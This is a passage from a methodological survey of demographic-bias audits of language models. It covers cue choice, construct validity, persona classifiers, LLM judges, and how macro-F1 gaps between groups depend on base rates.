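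The gaps between groups depended much more on the cue. Three attributes and eight sets of questions (counting the five kinds of advice separately) made 24 combinations. Explicit statements in the user's message produced significant differences in 20 of them, and names in the system message did so in one. Real earlier conversations, which the researchers consider the most natural cue, produced significant differences in nine, and another cue produced exactly the same pattern of differences in only two of those nine. Some gaps reversed between cues. Earlier conversations often led to lower scores for White users and higher ones for Black users, while explicit statements did the opposite on the Reddit posts and the political writing.

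Weeber and colleagues think models take an explicit statement as a signal to use the information, even when it has nothing to do with the question. They warn that audits relying on such statements may overestimate how much models adjust to users in practice. The counts don't show how large the gaps were. On the Reddit task, each group had up to 52,500 responses per cue, enough for a very small difference to be statistically significant.

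Giving the models any cue about the user also made them agree less often with Reddit's verdict, by up to seven percentage points. This might have been due to the extra text rather than what it said about the user, as seems to have happened with Llama's science questions. The only control was the question without a cue. Adding a control with an irrelevant detail, such as the user having a blue front door, would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

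### Whether the cues measure one thing

In *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) draw a harsher conclusion from the same kind of disagreement. A measurement has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. An auditor who uses names to report how a model treats Black users is assuming that names, dialect and plain statements all measure the same underlying behaviour. If they do, different cues for one group should change the answers in similar ways, and the same type of cue for different groups should change them in different ways.

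To test this, the researchers started with 501 requests for advice on health, salaries and law, and varied them to make about 14,400. They signalled race and gender through names, earlier conversations and notes written like a saved memory ("User is a Black male"), and race through dialect as well. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. For each request, they measured the shift caused by a cue by subtracting the average answer without a cue from the average answer with one. They then checked whether different cues shifted the same requests in the same direction.

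| Shifts being compared, for race | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same group, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same group, earlier conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Same group, names and explicit statements | 0.84 |
| Same group, earlier conversations and other cues | 0.70 |
| Same group, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |

Subtracting the baseline removes the differences between requests that push up raw correlations, which probably explains much of why these figures are lower than Weeber and colleagues'. In the last row, how the researchers signalled race mattered more than which race they signalled. The gaps were also unstable. On the same legal questions, some cues led GPT-5.2 to give Black users more favourable answers, while others led to less favourable ones.

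The researchers offer two explanations. First, models often miss the cue. When asked to guess the user's race, Llama 3.1 8B identified Black users 99.4% of the time from an explicit statement, 14.8% from dialect, 4.8% to 11.5% from names, and less than 2% from earlier conversations. Second, cues also introduce features unrelated to race. Earlier conversations raised the prompt's reading level by about five school grades, and reading level independently affected the answers.

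These results are better evidence that audits shouldn't rely on one cue than that they measure nothing coherent. An auditor would find the 0.98 correlation between Black and White users if the models treated both groups almost the same, which would be good news about the models and not a fault in the method. The calculation also subtracts the same baseline from every result, so if putting any text before a question changes the answer, all the cues that add text there will appear to agree. Dialect rewords the request instead, which may partly explain why it agrees least with the other cues. An irrelevant-fact control would have helped here too, by showing how much of the agreement is unrelated to race.

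Abeliuk and colleagues reply that the inconsistency is to be expected, because some kinds of cue carry much more information than others and researchers shouldn't have treated them as interchangeable. This is a good explanation for gaps that shrink when the cue is weaker, but a less good one for gaps that reverse. A faint hint that a user is Black should have a smaller effect than a clear statement, not the opposite effect. A reversal is easier to explain if the cue also signals something else, such as social class, and Abeliuk and colleagues accept that names do.

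Both sides can agree that testing "I'm a woman" shows how the model responds to that statement, and that an auditor should also test names or earlier conversations before making claims about how the model treats women in general. This matters less for diet and parental status, because first names don't indicate either, and people who want a suitable recipe tell the model what they eat.

### Guessing the user from the answer

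The tests so far require choosing in advance what to measure. A reverse test avoids this by training a classifier to guess the user's group from the response. If the model answers every group alike, the classifier can do no better than chance, so accuracy above chance reveals a difference, even one that nobody thought to look for.

In *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services*, Wang, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tried this with emails to a university librarian. The emails asked, for example, how a sports team got its name. The sender's name signalled sex and race, and a note at the end stated whether the sender was a student, a member of staff, an outsider and so on. Six models answered about 2,500 emails each. The researchers then trained three kinds of classifier to predict the sender's attributes from the most characteristic words in the responses,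 after masking titles such as "Mr" and "Ms" that would have revealed the sender's sex.

| What the classifiers guessed | Chance | Highest accuracy | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 50.0% | 55.0% | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Race or ethnicity, six groups | 16.7% | 19.0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Role at the university, six groups | 16.7% | 54.4% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

The responses of all six models revealed the user's role. For sex and race, the researchers counted only two results as significant, both for Llama 3.1 8B. Its 55.0% for sex was largely due to one word, "dear", which appeared in 66.2% of responses to women and 48.4% of those to men. Its 18.6% for race had no identifiable source. Claude's 19.0% for race was higher but varied too much between runs to count as significant.

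Counting results this way requires a correction for multiple comparisons. Testing six models with three classifiers and two sets of words takes 36 tests for each attribute. If the attribute has no effect and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there will be nearly two false alarms on average, and at least one about 84% of the time if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Wang and colleagues describe 36 comparisons but divide by 18, which gives a threshold of 0.0028 instead of 0.0014. Judging by their confidence intervals, the result for sex would probably remain significant at the stricter threshold and the one for race would not.

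The small design needs the same correction. It has six pairs of groups (three for gender and one for each of the other attributes), so five measures would give 30 comparisons and a threshold of 0.0017. This lower threshold makes real but modest differences harder to detect, which is a good reason to choose only a few measures beforehand.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models showed no bias by race and only a minor bias by sex, in one model. Their test doesn't fully support that, because the classifiers were weak and could have missed real differences. Guessing "woman" whenever a Llama response contained "dear" and "man" otherwise would have been right 58.9% of the time, more often than any of the three trained classifiers. Counts of common words would also miss a wrong fact or a less useful book recommendation. And the emails stated the user's role but only hinted at sex and race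 through names. Tonneau and colleagues found that a model often doesn't pick up such hints, so the models may have responded more strongly to role just because they were told it.

High accuracy is also hard to interpret. A classifier could identify vegans almost perfectly from the dinner plans a model writes for them, because the plans contain tofu and no chicken, but this would show only that the model took the stated diet into account. The test is more informative if researchers use requests where the attribute shouldn't matter, such as explaining compound interest, and remove any sentence in the answers that repeats what the user said. Even then, the test can't show which users got better answers.

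### From scripted prompts to real conversations

Most of these tests attach a cue to a question that researchers wrote or selected, then score a single response. Abeliuk and colleagues argue that audits should be closer to how people use chatbots. They would still keep the request the same while changing the cue, but would use cues that real users give, both alone and in combination. They also want audits to measure several aspects of each answer, chosen in advance, and to cover several turns where possible, since effects that look minor in one answer may build up over a conversation.

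These aims conflict, as they acknowledge. People from different backgrounds phrase the same request differently, so holding the wording fixed removes something the model would respond to in real use, but letting it vary makes it unclear what caused any difference in the answers. They kept the wording fixed in their own test. They put "My name is" and a Chilean name, in Spanish, before requests for advice in nine areas, and scored one response from each of three models.

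Most of the overall effects were small and not significant. The clearest differences were in job advice, where GPT-4o mini was more positive towards people whose names suggested high social status and Qwen 2.5 7B was more positive towards those whose names suggested low status. The researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons across areas, models and measures together, and advise treating such patterns as descriptive.

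Real conversations would be better evidence of what users experience, but the large public collections don't record who the users are, and gathering that information raises problems of consent and privacy. Auditors can partly avoid this problem for diet and parental status, because people often mention them. For example, an auditor could take real messages that mention the user's children, change only that mention and send both versions. The rest of the message would keep its natural wording, but it may also contain details that imply the user has children, such as a school run or a bedtime, and the auditor would have to find and change those too.

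## Classifiers that judge whether a sentence reflects a persona

The small design produces about 216,000 sentences from a single model. Labelling them by hand at ten seconds each would take 600 hours, and the labeller would probably become less careful over time. A persona classifier therefore does most of the labelling, and people check a sample.

Some classifiers take the user's request as input, along with the persona and the sentence. Without the request, "Take it slowly at first" could be about exercise or chillies. Many classifiers calculate a probability before giving a label, and the auditor chooses the threshold it must reach for the sentence to count as reflecting the persona. A sentence that scores 0.6 counts with a threshold of 0.5 but not 0.7, so two auditors can get different totals from the same classifier.

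Labelling individual sentences instead of whole answers picks up details that an average would hide. In *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025) describe GPT-4o writing essays as someone neither extroverted nor introverted. One essay kept switching between loving company and wanting to be alone, so it seemed neutral as a whole although none of its scored sentences did. Similarly, a dinner plan could contain one patronising sentence among 30 good ones. However, a sentence labelled on its own loses its context. For example, "Swap it for toasted breadcrumbs" reflects a vegan diet only if "it" refers to the parmesan.

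### Five questions about one sentence

"Reflects the persona" can mean at least five things. The table applies these meanings to three sentences, each from an answer to a different user: a vegan who wants dinner ideas, a parent of two planning a day out, and a 68-year-old who wants an exercise plan.

| Question | "Try this lentil curry" (vegan) | "Pack snacks for the kids" (parent) | "Take it slowly at first" (aged 68) |
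|---|---|---|---|
| Does it mention the persona? | No | Yes | No |
| Does it follow from the persona? | No, since a vegan may dislike lentils | Partly: the user has kids, but they may not need snacks | No, since many people of 68 are fit |
| Does it merely fit the persona? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it contradict the persona? | Only if the recipe uses ghee or yoghurt | No | No |
| Does it use the persona appropriately? | Yes | Yes, if the kids are coming | Yes for a beginner, but it could patronise a runner |

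A classifier that checks for mentions would count only one of these three sentences. Checking for fit would count all three, but also "Bring a large pan of water to the boil", which fits everybody. Two auditors could therefore assess the same answers and report different results, one finding that a third of the sentences reflect the persona and the other that all of them do.

A classifier that reads one sentence at a time cannot tell whether the model wrote that sentence because of the persona. Models also give lentil curry recipes to meat eaters, and advice to start slowly probably suits a 28-year-old beginner as well as an older one. The auditor still has to compare the answers to both prompts in the counterfactual pair.

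Researchers often merge these questions. *$Q^{2}$* (2021), a method for checking whether a chatbot's remarks are consistent with their sources, counts a remark as inconsistent with a persona if it fits the persona but isn't based on it, on the grounds that remarks should have some basis in the persona or the earlier conversation. This can help catch a chatbot that invents a life story, but in an audit of dinner plans it would count boiling water as inconsistent with being vegan. *Evaluating Coherence in Dialogue Systems using Entailment* (2019) treats any on-topic reply as following from the conversation, which merges "follows from" with "is appropriate".

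### Learning from people's own posts

Some classifiers predict an attribute from the way people write. For *Personalized Dialogue Generation with Diversified Traits*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2019) collected 56 million posts and comments from the Chinese social network Weibo, where 8.5 million users had given details such as their gender, age and location. They called the collection PersonalDialog and trained classifiers to predict these three traits.

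A single post often contains no clue about its writer, so the researchers joined 20 posts by users who shared a trait, such as 20 posts by women, and had the classifier label each set. Their best classifier got 90.6% right for gender, 78.3% for age in four bands and 62.0% for location in ten regions. The categories within each trait had equal numbers of examples, so guessing would have scored 50%, 25% and 10%.

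These scores are good for 2019, but they don't show how well the classifier would label single sentences in an audit. It would almost certainly do worse on a sentence, which has about a twentieth of the text. It also learned to predict who wrote a post, while an auditor wants to know which user an answer was written for, and women's posts may not resemble advice to women.

The researchers then used the classifiers to score dialogue models that wrote replies as a person with given traits. A model scored well on gender if the classifier could identify the gender the model was supposed to express. The best model scored 77.9%, compared with 50.2% for a model that received no traits.

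A model can raise this score by writing in a more stereotyped way. Zheng, Chen and colleagues describe "come on come on" as a phrase women commonly use, and their examples associate formal wording with older speakers and slang with younger ones. Most of what a woman writes could have been written by anyone, so if a model imitated women accurately, the classifier often couldn't identify the gender. A model that exaggerated the differences would score higher and appear better at expressing gender.

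The circularity is even clearer in one of their test sets. They wanted replies in which people had revealed their gender, so they picked those that their classifier had labelled correctly with the highest confidence. The same classifier then identified the gender behind these human replies 100.0% of the time, as expected given how they were chosen. The model that received no traits also scored 85.3% on this set, probably because the posts it was answering already hinted at the other person's gender.

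Auditors face the same problem with a user's gender or age. An explanation of compound interest for a woman should contain no trace of her gender. If a classifier has to decide whether the explanation reflects "woman", it can find only an outright mention or a stereotype as evidence, such as the talk of life goals and discipline in *DAIQ*'s investing example. An auditor who treats a high score as good personalisation will therefore reward stereotyping.

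The same score can be useful if the auditor treats it as a warning and then reads the sentences. Some will be reasonable, such as advice on iron for someone who has heavy periods. The classifier also needs a "no trace" label, which should be the most common label when gender is irrelevant to the request.

### Comparing the sentence with the persona

Another approach is *natural language inference*, in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether, if the first is true, the second must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). "I have two children" entails "I have children", contradicts "I have no children" and is neutral towards "I have a dog". The order matters, since "I have children" doesn't entail "I have two children".

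*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018) used natural language inference to find remarks that contradict a speaker's persona or earlier remarks. Its sentence pairs come from PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between people playing assigned characters. Later researchers used such data to make chatbots more consistent, according to *MoCoRP* (2025). The pairs are fairly easy to classify. In *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation* (2026), Shin, Lee and Lim trained BERT, an older language model for analysing text, on these pairs, and it labelled 90.2% of the test pairs correctly.

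Advice is harder, because much of it consists of instructions. "Try this lentil curry" is neither true nor false, so nothing can entail it. An auditor could get around this by writing out what each sentence takes for granted:

- "Pack snacks for the kids" takes for granted that the user has children, which follows from "I have two children".
- "Take it slowly at first" takes for granted that the user isn't used to exercise, which doesn't follow from "I'm 68".
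- "Since you're a busy mom" takes for granted that the user is busy and a woman, and neither follows from having two children.

This would turn an inference classifier into a detector of unsupported guesses, which is close to what an audit for stereotypes needs. But a person or another model would first have to write out the assumptions correctly, and a score of 90.2% on PersonaChat doesn't show how well that would work.

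The classifier also has to distinguish the user's persona from the chatbot's, because chatbots can have personas too. In an example from *Bilateral Personalized Dialogue Generation with Contrastive Learning* (Li and Deng, 2021), a user from Beijing invites a robot from Guangzhou to visit. The reply "Yes, I want to go to Beijing" takes the user's persona into account, while "Yes, I want to go to Guangzhou" mixes up the two personas. Li and Deng trained a classifier to label replies as containing the user's persona, the robot's or neither.

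The classifier was right 90.2% of the time, coincidentally the same figure as for BERT. Always answering "neither" would have scored 60%, because three in five of the replies had that label. The labels came from a script of simple rules rather than from people, so the 90.2% measures how well the classifier imitated the script. If the script missed a hint about the user, the classifier was marked correct for missing it too.

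Li and Deng then scored dialogue models by adding the probabilities for "user" and "robot", so a reply that talked only about the robot could get the maximum score. An auditor who used the classifier would need to report the two probabilities separately.

### Whether the persona belongs in the answer

A sentence can be consistent with a persona but not belong in the answer. Shin, Lee and Lim tested whether existing scores account for this. They had four models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1, continue conversations while playing a character. The models received all the facts about the character, selected facts, or none. The researchers scored the replies with their BERT classifier, adding one point for each fact a reply entailed and subtracting one for each fact it contradicted.

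In the most telling cases, the other speaker's last remark had nothing to do with any of the facts, so the best reply would probably mention none of them. Replies averaged 0.112 when the models had no facts and 0.919 when they had all of them. Replies therefore scored higher for bringing in the persona, even where it was irrelevant. By the same standard, "As a vegan parent of two, you'll want to understand compound interest" would score higher than a plain explanation.

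Shin, Lee and Lim propose a different score, based on topics. GPT-4o labels the topics of the last remark and the reply, and the score is higher the more closely they match. The researchers average the score separately over remarks where the persona is relevant (a) and remarks where it isn't (b). They combine the averages as 2ab / (a + b), so that a model can't score well by always ignoring the persona. Such a model might get 0.1 for a and 0.9 for b, which gives 0.18 under the formula but 0.5 as an ordinary average.

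The new score hardly agrees with people, though. Across 500 replies, each rated by one person, its correlation with the ratings was 0.093, so it accounted for less than 1% of their variation. The older scores did even worse. In a second test, three people rated each of 100 replies. The correlation was 0.155, which was not statistically significant with so few replies. The raters also barely agreed with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to Cohen's kappa, was only 0.155.

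The researchers conclude that appropriateness is inherently subjective. That may be right, but "appropriate" is also vague, and raters might agree more on a narrower question, such as whether the sentence changes something that, under the auditor's plan, the user's diet could change. Matching topics also wouldn't catch stereotypes, because a 68-year-old who asks about exercise and gets only chair exercises has still received an on-topic answer.

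### A language model as the judge

Auditors can also describe the persona to a language model and ask it to label each sentence, which requires no training data. Shin, Oh and colleagues did this for personality traits. They had GPT-4o score each sentence from 1 to 5, for example from very introverted to very extroverted, and dropped sentences with no sign of the trait, such as "What a whirlwind few weeks it's been!".

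To check GPT-4o's scores, six people compared 250 pairs of sentences and chose which sentence in each pair showed more of a trait. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, was between 0.67 and 0.76 for the five traits. If there were no ties, GPT-4o and the people agreed on roughly 84% to 88% of the pairs. Agreement was much higher than for the topic score, probably because the question was narrower.

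However, the researchers used only pairs that GPT-4o had scored differently, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-4o dropped the right sentences. In an audit, the choice of which sentences to drop can matter more than the scores. Suppose three of the 30 sentences in a dinner plan reflect the user's diet. If the judge drops 24 of the others for showing no sign of any diet, the share that reflects the user's diet rises from 10% to 50%.

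Better instructions can help the judge. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) checked whether they had trained models out of characters such as "impolite" and "sycophantic". They gave the judge a definition of each character and a list of what doesn't count, such as being direct or long-winded. The judge scored each response from 0 to 4 and could decline to score any it couldn't assess. For an audit, the definition of "parent" might similarly exclude quick recipes unless the answer gives the user's children as the reason.

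Li, Shi and colleagues also had a judge score the quality of each response separately. Two training methods seemed to have removed most of a model's impoliteness, with scores of about 74 and 75 out of 100, but their quality scores were about 1 out of 100. The model was less rude because its responses had mostly stopped making sense. An auditor who counts only stereotyped sentences could likewise miss that a model gives older users short, useless answers.

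A judge can also share the biases of the model it judges. Shin, Oh and colleagues tested GPT-4o and also used it as the judge, so it scored its own writing. If a model associates mothers with quick recipes, it may write more of them for mothers and then, as the judge, fail to flag them as unusual. The researchers acknowledge that the judge's biases could affect their results, but note that its judgments agreed with people's. That is reassuring about extroversion, but they didn't test gender, age or parenthood, where the people might share the model's stereotypes.

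Li, Shi and colleagues used a judge from a different company, DeepSeek, to score models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. This is a sensible precaution, though models from different companies learn from much of the same web text and may have picked up the same associations. The DeepSeek model also helped select the training examples. If it misjudged impoliteness, the error would have affected both the training and the test.

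### Human text and generated text

Classifiers trained on people's writing may do badly on a chatbot's. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023) showed this for toxicity (rude or hateful language) in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*. They trained BERT on comments from a news site, then tested it on human-labelled text from GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT's models.

The toxicity classifier's F1 score was 0.54 when GPT-3 continued sentences from the web, and 0.16 when GPT-3 made up what somebody in a given profession had said in a heated conversation. The classifier and the definition of toxicity were the same, but the prompts led to different kinds of text. A persona classifier that works on dinner plans could similarly fail on salary advice from the same model.

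A classifier can learn a shortcut that works only on its training text. If rude comments on a forum tend to contain more grammatical mistakes, it can treat bad grammar as a sign of rudeness and miss fluent insults. Zheng, Shi and colleagues tested an extreme version by having GPT-3 add grammatical mistakes to the toxic comments in the training data and to the harmless ones in the test data. The classifier was right only 6% of the time on the test data, because it had learned to treat mistakes as a sign of toxicity.

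A classifier can take a similar shortcut with the training data in *Evaluating Coherence in Dialogue Systems using Entailment*, where the "contradictions" are strings of words picked at random from a conversation. It can recognise them by their broken grammar, so it would be unlikely to flag a grammatical sentence such as "Brown the mince first" in a recipe for a vegan.

A classifier trained on PersonalDialog might make the opposite error with chatbots. If it treats formal wording as a sign of age, it could label nearly every answer from a polite chatbot as meant for an older user.

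Even new text from the same source as the training data can cause problems for a classifier. Zaitsev (2026), in *An Annotation Scheme and Classifier for Personal Facts in Dialogue*, trained a small model to sort facts that people state about themselves into categories such as preferences, possessions, demographics and relationships. The model also decides, among other things, whether a sentence contains one usable personal fact. The 2,779 training and test examples came from a collection of long conversations, chosen to cover many topics.

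Zaitsev trained the classifier five times, changing only the random starting point and the training examples. All five versions did well on the test examples, but across the whole collection of nearly 56,000 facts, the share labelled unusable ranged from 21% to 40% depending on the version. An auditor who had trained only one version would not have known how much its figure depended on chance.

### Why "vegan" is easier than "parent"

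Zaitsev's classifier labels users' messages, so it can't score a chatbot's answers, but it could help an auditor find real messages in which users mention their diet or children. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, was 81.6%, compared with 72.9% for GPT-5.4-mini, the best of the language models Zaitsev prompted to do the same job. The gap was much smaller for the main categories alone, 79.4% to 76.5%, and a larger model might have closed it.

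The overall score does not show how much the classifier's performance varied by category. It scored 84.8% on demographics and 50.2% on relationships. The relationships score is very uncertain because each test included only about eight examples, so one more correct answer would noticeably change the result.

It isn't clear which score applies to parents. Zaitsev's definitions put having children under demographics, but the instructions for the language models that first drafted the labels put "I have a daughter" under relationships. A careful labeller could follow either, and the classifier can't reliably learn where parenthood belongs if the rules are inconsistent.

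Diet is easier to judge, at least in recipes, because the ingredients settle most cases. Beef mince contradicts a vegan diet, chickpeas fit it, and replacing butter with olive oil may well reflect it. Two people given the recipe and a definition of "vegan" would seldom disagree, except perhaps about foods such as honey. The word "vegan" is less reliable evidence of a person's diet than the ingredients are. Zaitsev's classifier classed "I know a vegan place" as a personal fact, although someone who knows a vegan restaurant may well eat meat.

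Parental status can't be checked against a list of ingredients, as diet can. "Pack snacks for the kids" clearly reflects a parent persona, but "Ready in 20 minutes", "This freezes well" and "Keep the chilli on the side" could be for anyone. A classifier that has learned to associate parents with quick, mild food will flag all three. It will also miss a sentence that accounts for children without mentioning them, such as "Choose the hotel with the fenced pool".

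Here are invented results for one classifier, with 100 sentences from answers to each group.

| | Vegan users | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that truly reflect the persona | 40 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged by the classifier | 38 | 11 |
| Other sentences, wrongly flagged | 2 | 12 |
| Total flagged | 40 | 23 |
| Sentences labelled correctly | 96 | 79 |

Of the 23 sentences the classifier flagged for parents, 12 were flagged wrongly, and most of those might be quick recipes. An auditor who read the 23 as examples of how the model adapts to parents would mostly be seeing the classifier's own assumptions. The overall results hide this problem, because the classifier labels 175 of the 200 sentences (87.5%) correctly and its totals are close to the true ones, at 40 for vegans and 23 instead of 20 for parents.

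For parents, a better question is whether a sentence mentions the user's children or implies that the user has any. People can answer that fairly consistently, and the classifier no longer has to predict what parents like. This question would miss the quick recipes, but an auditor can check those without a persona classifier by comparing the cooking times in answers to parents with those in answers to everyone else.

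## Macro-F1 by group and what a gap in it means

Auditors usually summarize counts like those for vegan users and parents as one score per group, most often macro-F1. The classifier in that example scores 0.96 for vegans and 0.69 for parents. A similar gap can appear even when a classifier is equally good for both groups, so this one does not prove a serious failure on parents.

### From counts to a score

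In the answers to parents, the classifier flagged 23 sentences, and 11 of them truly reflected the persona. It missed another nine. Writing TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives, the score builds up like this:

- *Precision* is the share of flagged sentences that are truly positive, TP / (TP + FP). Here it is 11 / 23, or 0.48.
- *Recall*, another name for sensitivity, is TP / (TP + FN). Here it is 11 / 20, or 0.55.
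- *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Here it is 22 / 43, or 0.51.
- *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. If "does not reflect the persona" is the class to find, F1 is 0.87, and the average of 0.51 and 0.87 is 0.69.

Like Shin, Lee and Lim's topic score, which also used a harmonic mean, F1 stays close to the lower of its two inputs.

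Some researchers use "macro-F1" for a different formula, the harmonic mean of precision averaged over the classes and recall averaged over the classes. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that this version is never lower than the average of the F1 scores and can be higher by almost 0.5. In one of their examples, a classifier that gets only 200 of 10,200 items right has an average F1 of 0.02 but scores 0.50 on the harmonic-mean version. They recommend averaging the F1 scores, because the harmonic-mean version gives overly high scores to classifiers that lean heavily towards one class.

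Readers often can't tell which formula a paper used. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) checked 42 overview papers from SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, and found that fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their metric. One team discovered too late that it had developed its system using a different macro-F1 from the organisers'.

### What the score is a score of

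Studies report F1 by group for two purposes. In some, the language model is the classifier. It labels sentences that people have also labelled, and F1 measures how well its labels match theirs.

In other studies, a model writes text that should reflect a persona, a separate classifier predicts the persona from the text, and the researchers compare the prediction with the intended persona. The tests of dialogue models on PersonalDialog worked this way, as does *Point of Order* (2025), in which models imitate real speakers from public bodies such as a school board. The study trains one classifier per speaker to recognise that person's style, then measures how often it attributes the imitations to that speaker. It also reports each classifier's precision, recall and F1. Readers need these scores because imitations of a speaker may fail either because they are poor or because that speaker's classifier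 is inaccurate.

Neither kind of score shows whether users in a group got worse answers. A low score for "parent" could mean that a model misreads sentences about parents, that it writes for parents much as it does for everyone else, or that the classifier can't recognise a parent persona.

### A gap from the base rate alone

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 for both vegans and meat eaters, and an auditor labels 200 sentences from the answers given to each group. Half the sentences for vegans reflect the user's diet, but only a tenth of those for meat eaters do, because eating meat rules out few recipes.

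| | Vegans | Meat eaters |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that truly reflect the persona | 100 | 20 |
| True positives | 90 | 18 |
| False negatives | 10 | 2 |
| False positives | 10 | 18 |
| True negatives | 90 | 162 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| F1, reflects the persona | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| F1, does not | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The classifier labels 180 of the 200 sentences correctly in each group, and it is equally accurate on sentences that reflect the persona and sentences that do not. Macro-F1 is still 11 points lower for meat eaters, because 180 of their sentences do not reflect the persona. Mislabelling one in ten of those produces 18 false positives, as many as there are true positives, so precision falls to a half. If only 5% of the sentences reflected the persona, macro-F1 would be 0.71 at the same error rate.

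Base rates can also hide a real difference. If the classifier's sensitivity and specificity for vegans were only 0.79, both groups would have a macro-F1 of 0.79, even though the classifier made twice as many mistakes on vegans.

Opitz proves that macro-F1 depends on how common each class is, and describes a correction that weights the classes equally. For meat eaters, the auditor would multiply the counts for the 20 positive sentences by 5 and those for the 180 negative ones by 5/9, so that each class counts as 100. Macro-F1 is then 0.90, the same as for vegans.

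### Four models and nine labels

*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) gives macro-F1 for diet, gender, age and parental status across several models. The researchers work at Duolingo, whose language-learning app has fictional characters speak practice sentences. The company needs to know what each sentence implies about its speaker so that, for example, a child character doesn't say "My grandchildren are playing a lot".

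The researchers started with about 195,000 short texts in 22 languages, which people had labelled over a long period under loose rules. Language experts used GPT-4o to look for patterns in the old labels and then wrote stricter rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then labelled a large sample, and the researchers picked about two sentences where it disagreed with the old label for every one where it agreed. One trained person for each of 11 languages relabelled the selection, and a senior expert checked some of the results.

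This produced 3,000 sentences with labels for gender, age and parental status, and 2,362 with labels for diet and for a "serious" tone. Four models, all since surpassed by newer ones, then answered each yes-or-no question about the test sentences, using prompts based on the new rules. The table gives macro-F1 as a percentage. The share of positive sentences is calculated from the test sentences and those used to develop the prompts.

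| Label | Positive sentences | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 6.3% | 86.2 | 90.9 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| Female | 4.1% | 82.3 | 88.3 | 94.1 | 96.5 |
| Child | 7.2% | 66.9 | 66.5 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| Adult | 33.2% | 84.1 | 81.6 | 86.5 | 86.8 |
| Elderly | 3.8% | 84.5 | 81.2 | 91.5 | 94.5 |
| Parent | 4.7% | 88.1 | 83.9 | 92.9 | 92.4 |
| Meat-eater | 13.8% | 89.9 | 90.1 | 91.7 | 90.3 |
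| Vegetarian | 6.7% | 78.2 | 92.8 | 85.7 | 90.9 |
| Serious | 19.6% | 74.1 | 69.5 | 75.3 | 78.6 |

The table measures how well models classify sentences, not how well they serve men, women and parents. Claude's 96.5, for example, means that it is good at telling whether a sentence marks its speaker as a woman. The "male" and "female" scores come from the same sentences, most of which could be spoken by anyone. The labels also don't always reflect a user's actual diet, since the "meat-eater" prompt counts "Cats eat fish" as positive.

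Macro-F1 also overstates how well the models find the rare sentences. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 of 69.0 for "child" averages a high F1 on the many sentences without a child speaker and an F1 of 42.5 on the few with one. For this reason, Gao and colleagues use F1 on the positive class as their main measure.

### Reading across and down

A model with a smaller gap can still perform worse. Claude has the largest gap between "male" and "female" of the four models, 4.6 points, yet no other model does better on either label. Choosing the model with the smallest gap, GPT-4.1, would give worse results than Claude on "female" and no better ones on "male". The direction of the gap also varies, with DeepSeek and Gemini doing better on "male" and Claude and GPT-4.1 doing better on "female", so it is hard to attribute the gaps to the labels alone.

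All four models do badly on "child", scoring between 66.5 and 70.0. The base rate can't explain this, because positive sentences are more common for "child" than for "elderly", on which the models score between 81.2 and 94.5. When every model scores low on the same label, the data or the definition is a more likely cause than four separate failures. The relabelling supports this. Cohen's kappa between the old and new labels was 0.12 for "child" and 0.80 for "elderly", so people also found it hard to decide what makes a speaker sound like a child. The models could still share a weakness, because they learned from similar text.

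The gap also depends on which sentences the researchers selected. They later tested GPT-4.1 on a public subset with 400 sentences per label, in five languages, where 29% of the "child" sentences were positive. The model scored 86.6 for "child" and 95.6 for "elderly", a gap of 9 points compared with 22.5 in the earlier test. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of results directly, because the sampling and languages differ. These differences are also a good reason not to treat either gap as a fixed property of GPT-4.1.

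The models' scores are within two points of each other on "meat-eater", but on "vegetarian" they range from 78.2 for DeepSeek to 92.8 for Gemini. A gap that appears in only some models suggests that the models are the cause. Even so, some of GPT-4.1's errors came from treating questions such as "Is this pizza vegetarian?" as neutral. Under Duolingo's rules, these are signs of a vegetarian speaker, but plenty of people ask that question for a guest, and another team could reasonably have labelled it neutral.

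Claude's scores need extra caution because its disagreements with the old labels determined which sentences went into the test. The test therefore collected both Claude's mistakes, where the old label was right, and sentences that Claude had got right and people had got wrong. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

### Swapping the words in restaurant reviews

Scoring the same texts twice, with only the attribute changed, keeps the base rate constant. Laurence, Harris and colleagues (2025) did this in *Review GIDE* at the UK Health Security Agency, which wanted to use restaurant reviews to spot outbreaks of food poisoning. They used Llama 3.3 70B to classify Yelp reviews by whether they reported a stomach illness, and compared its answers with human labels.

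To test for bias, they took reviews that mentioned only men or only women and swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she". They also swapped words that implied marriage, such as "wife", with unmarried equivalents, such as "girlfriend". These are the macro-F1 scores, with the number of reviews in brackets.

| Terms in the review | As written | Altered to these terms |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.909 (429) | 0.914 (395) |
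| Female | 0.914 (395) | 0.911 (429) |
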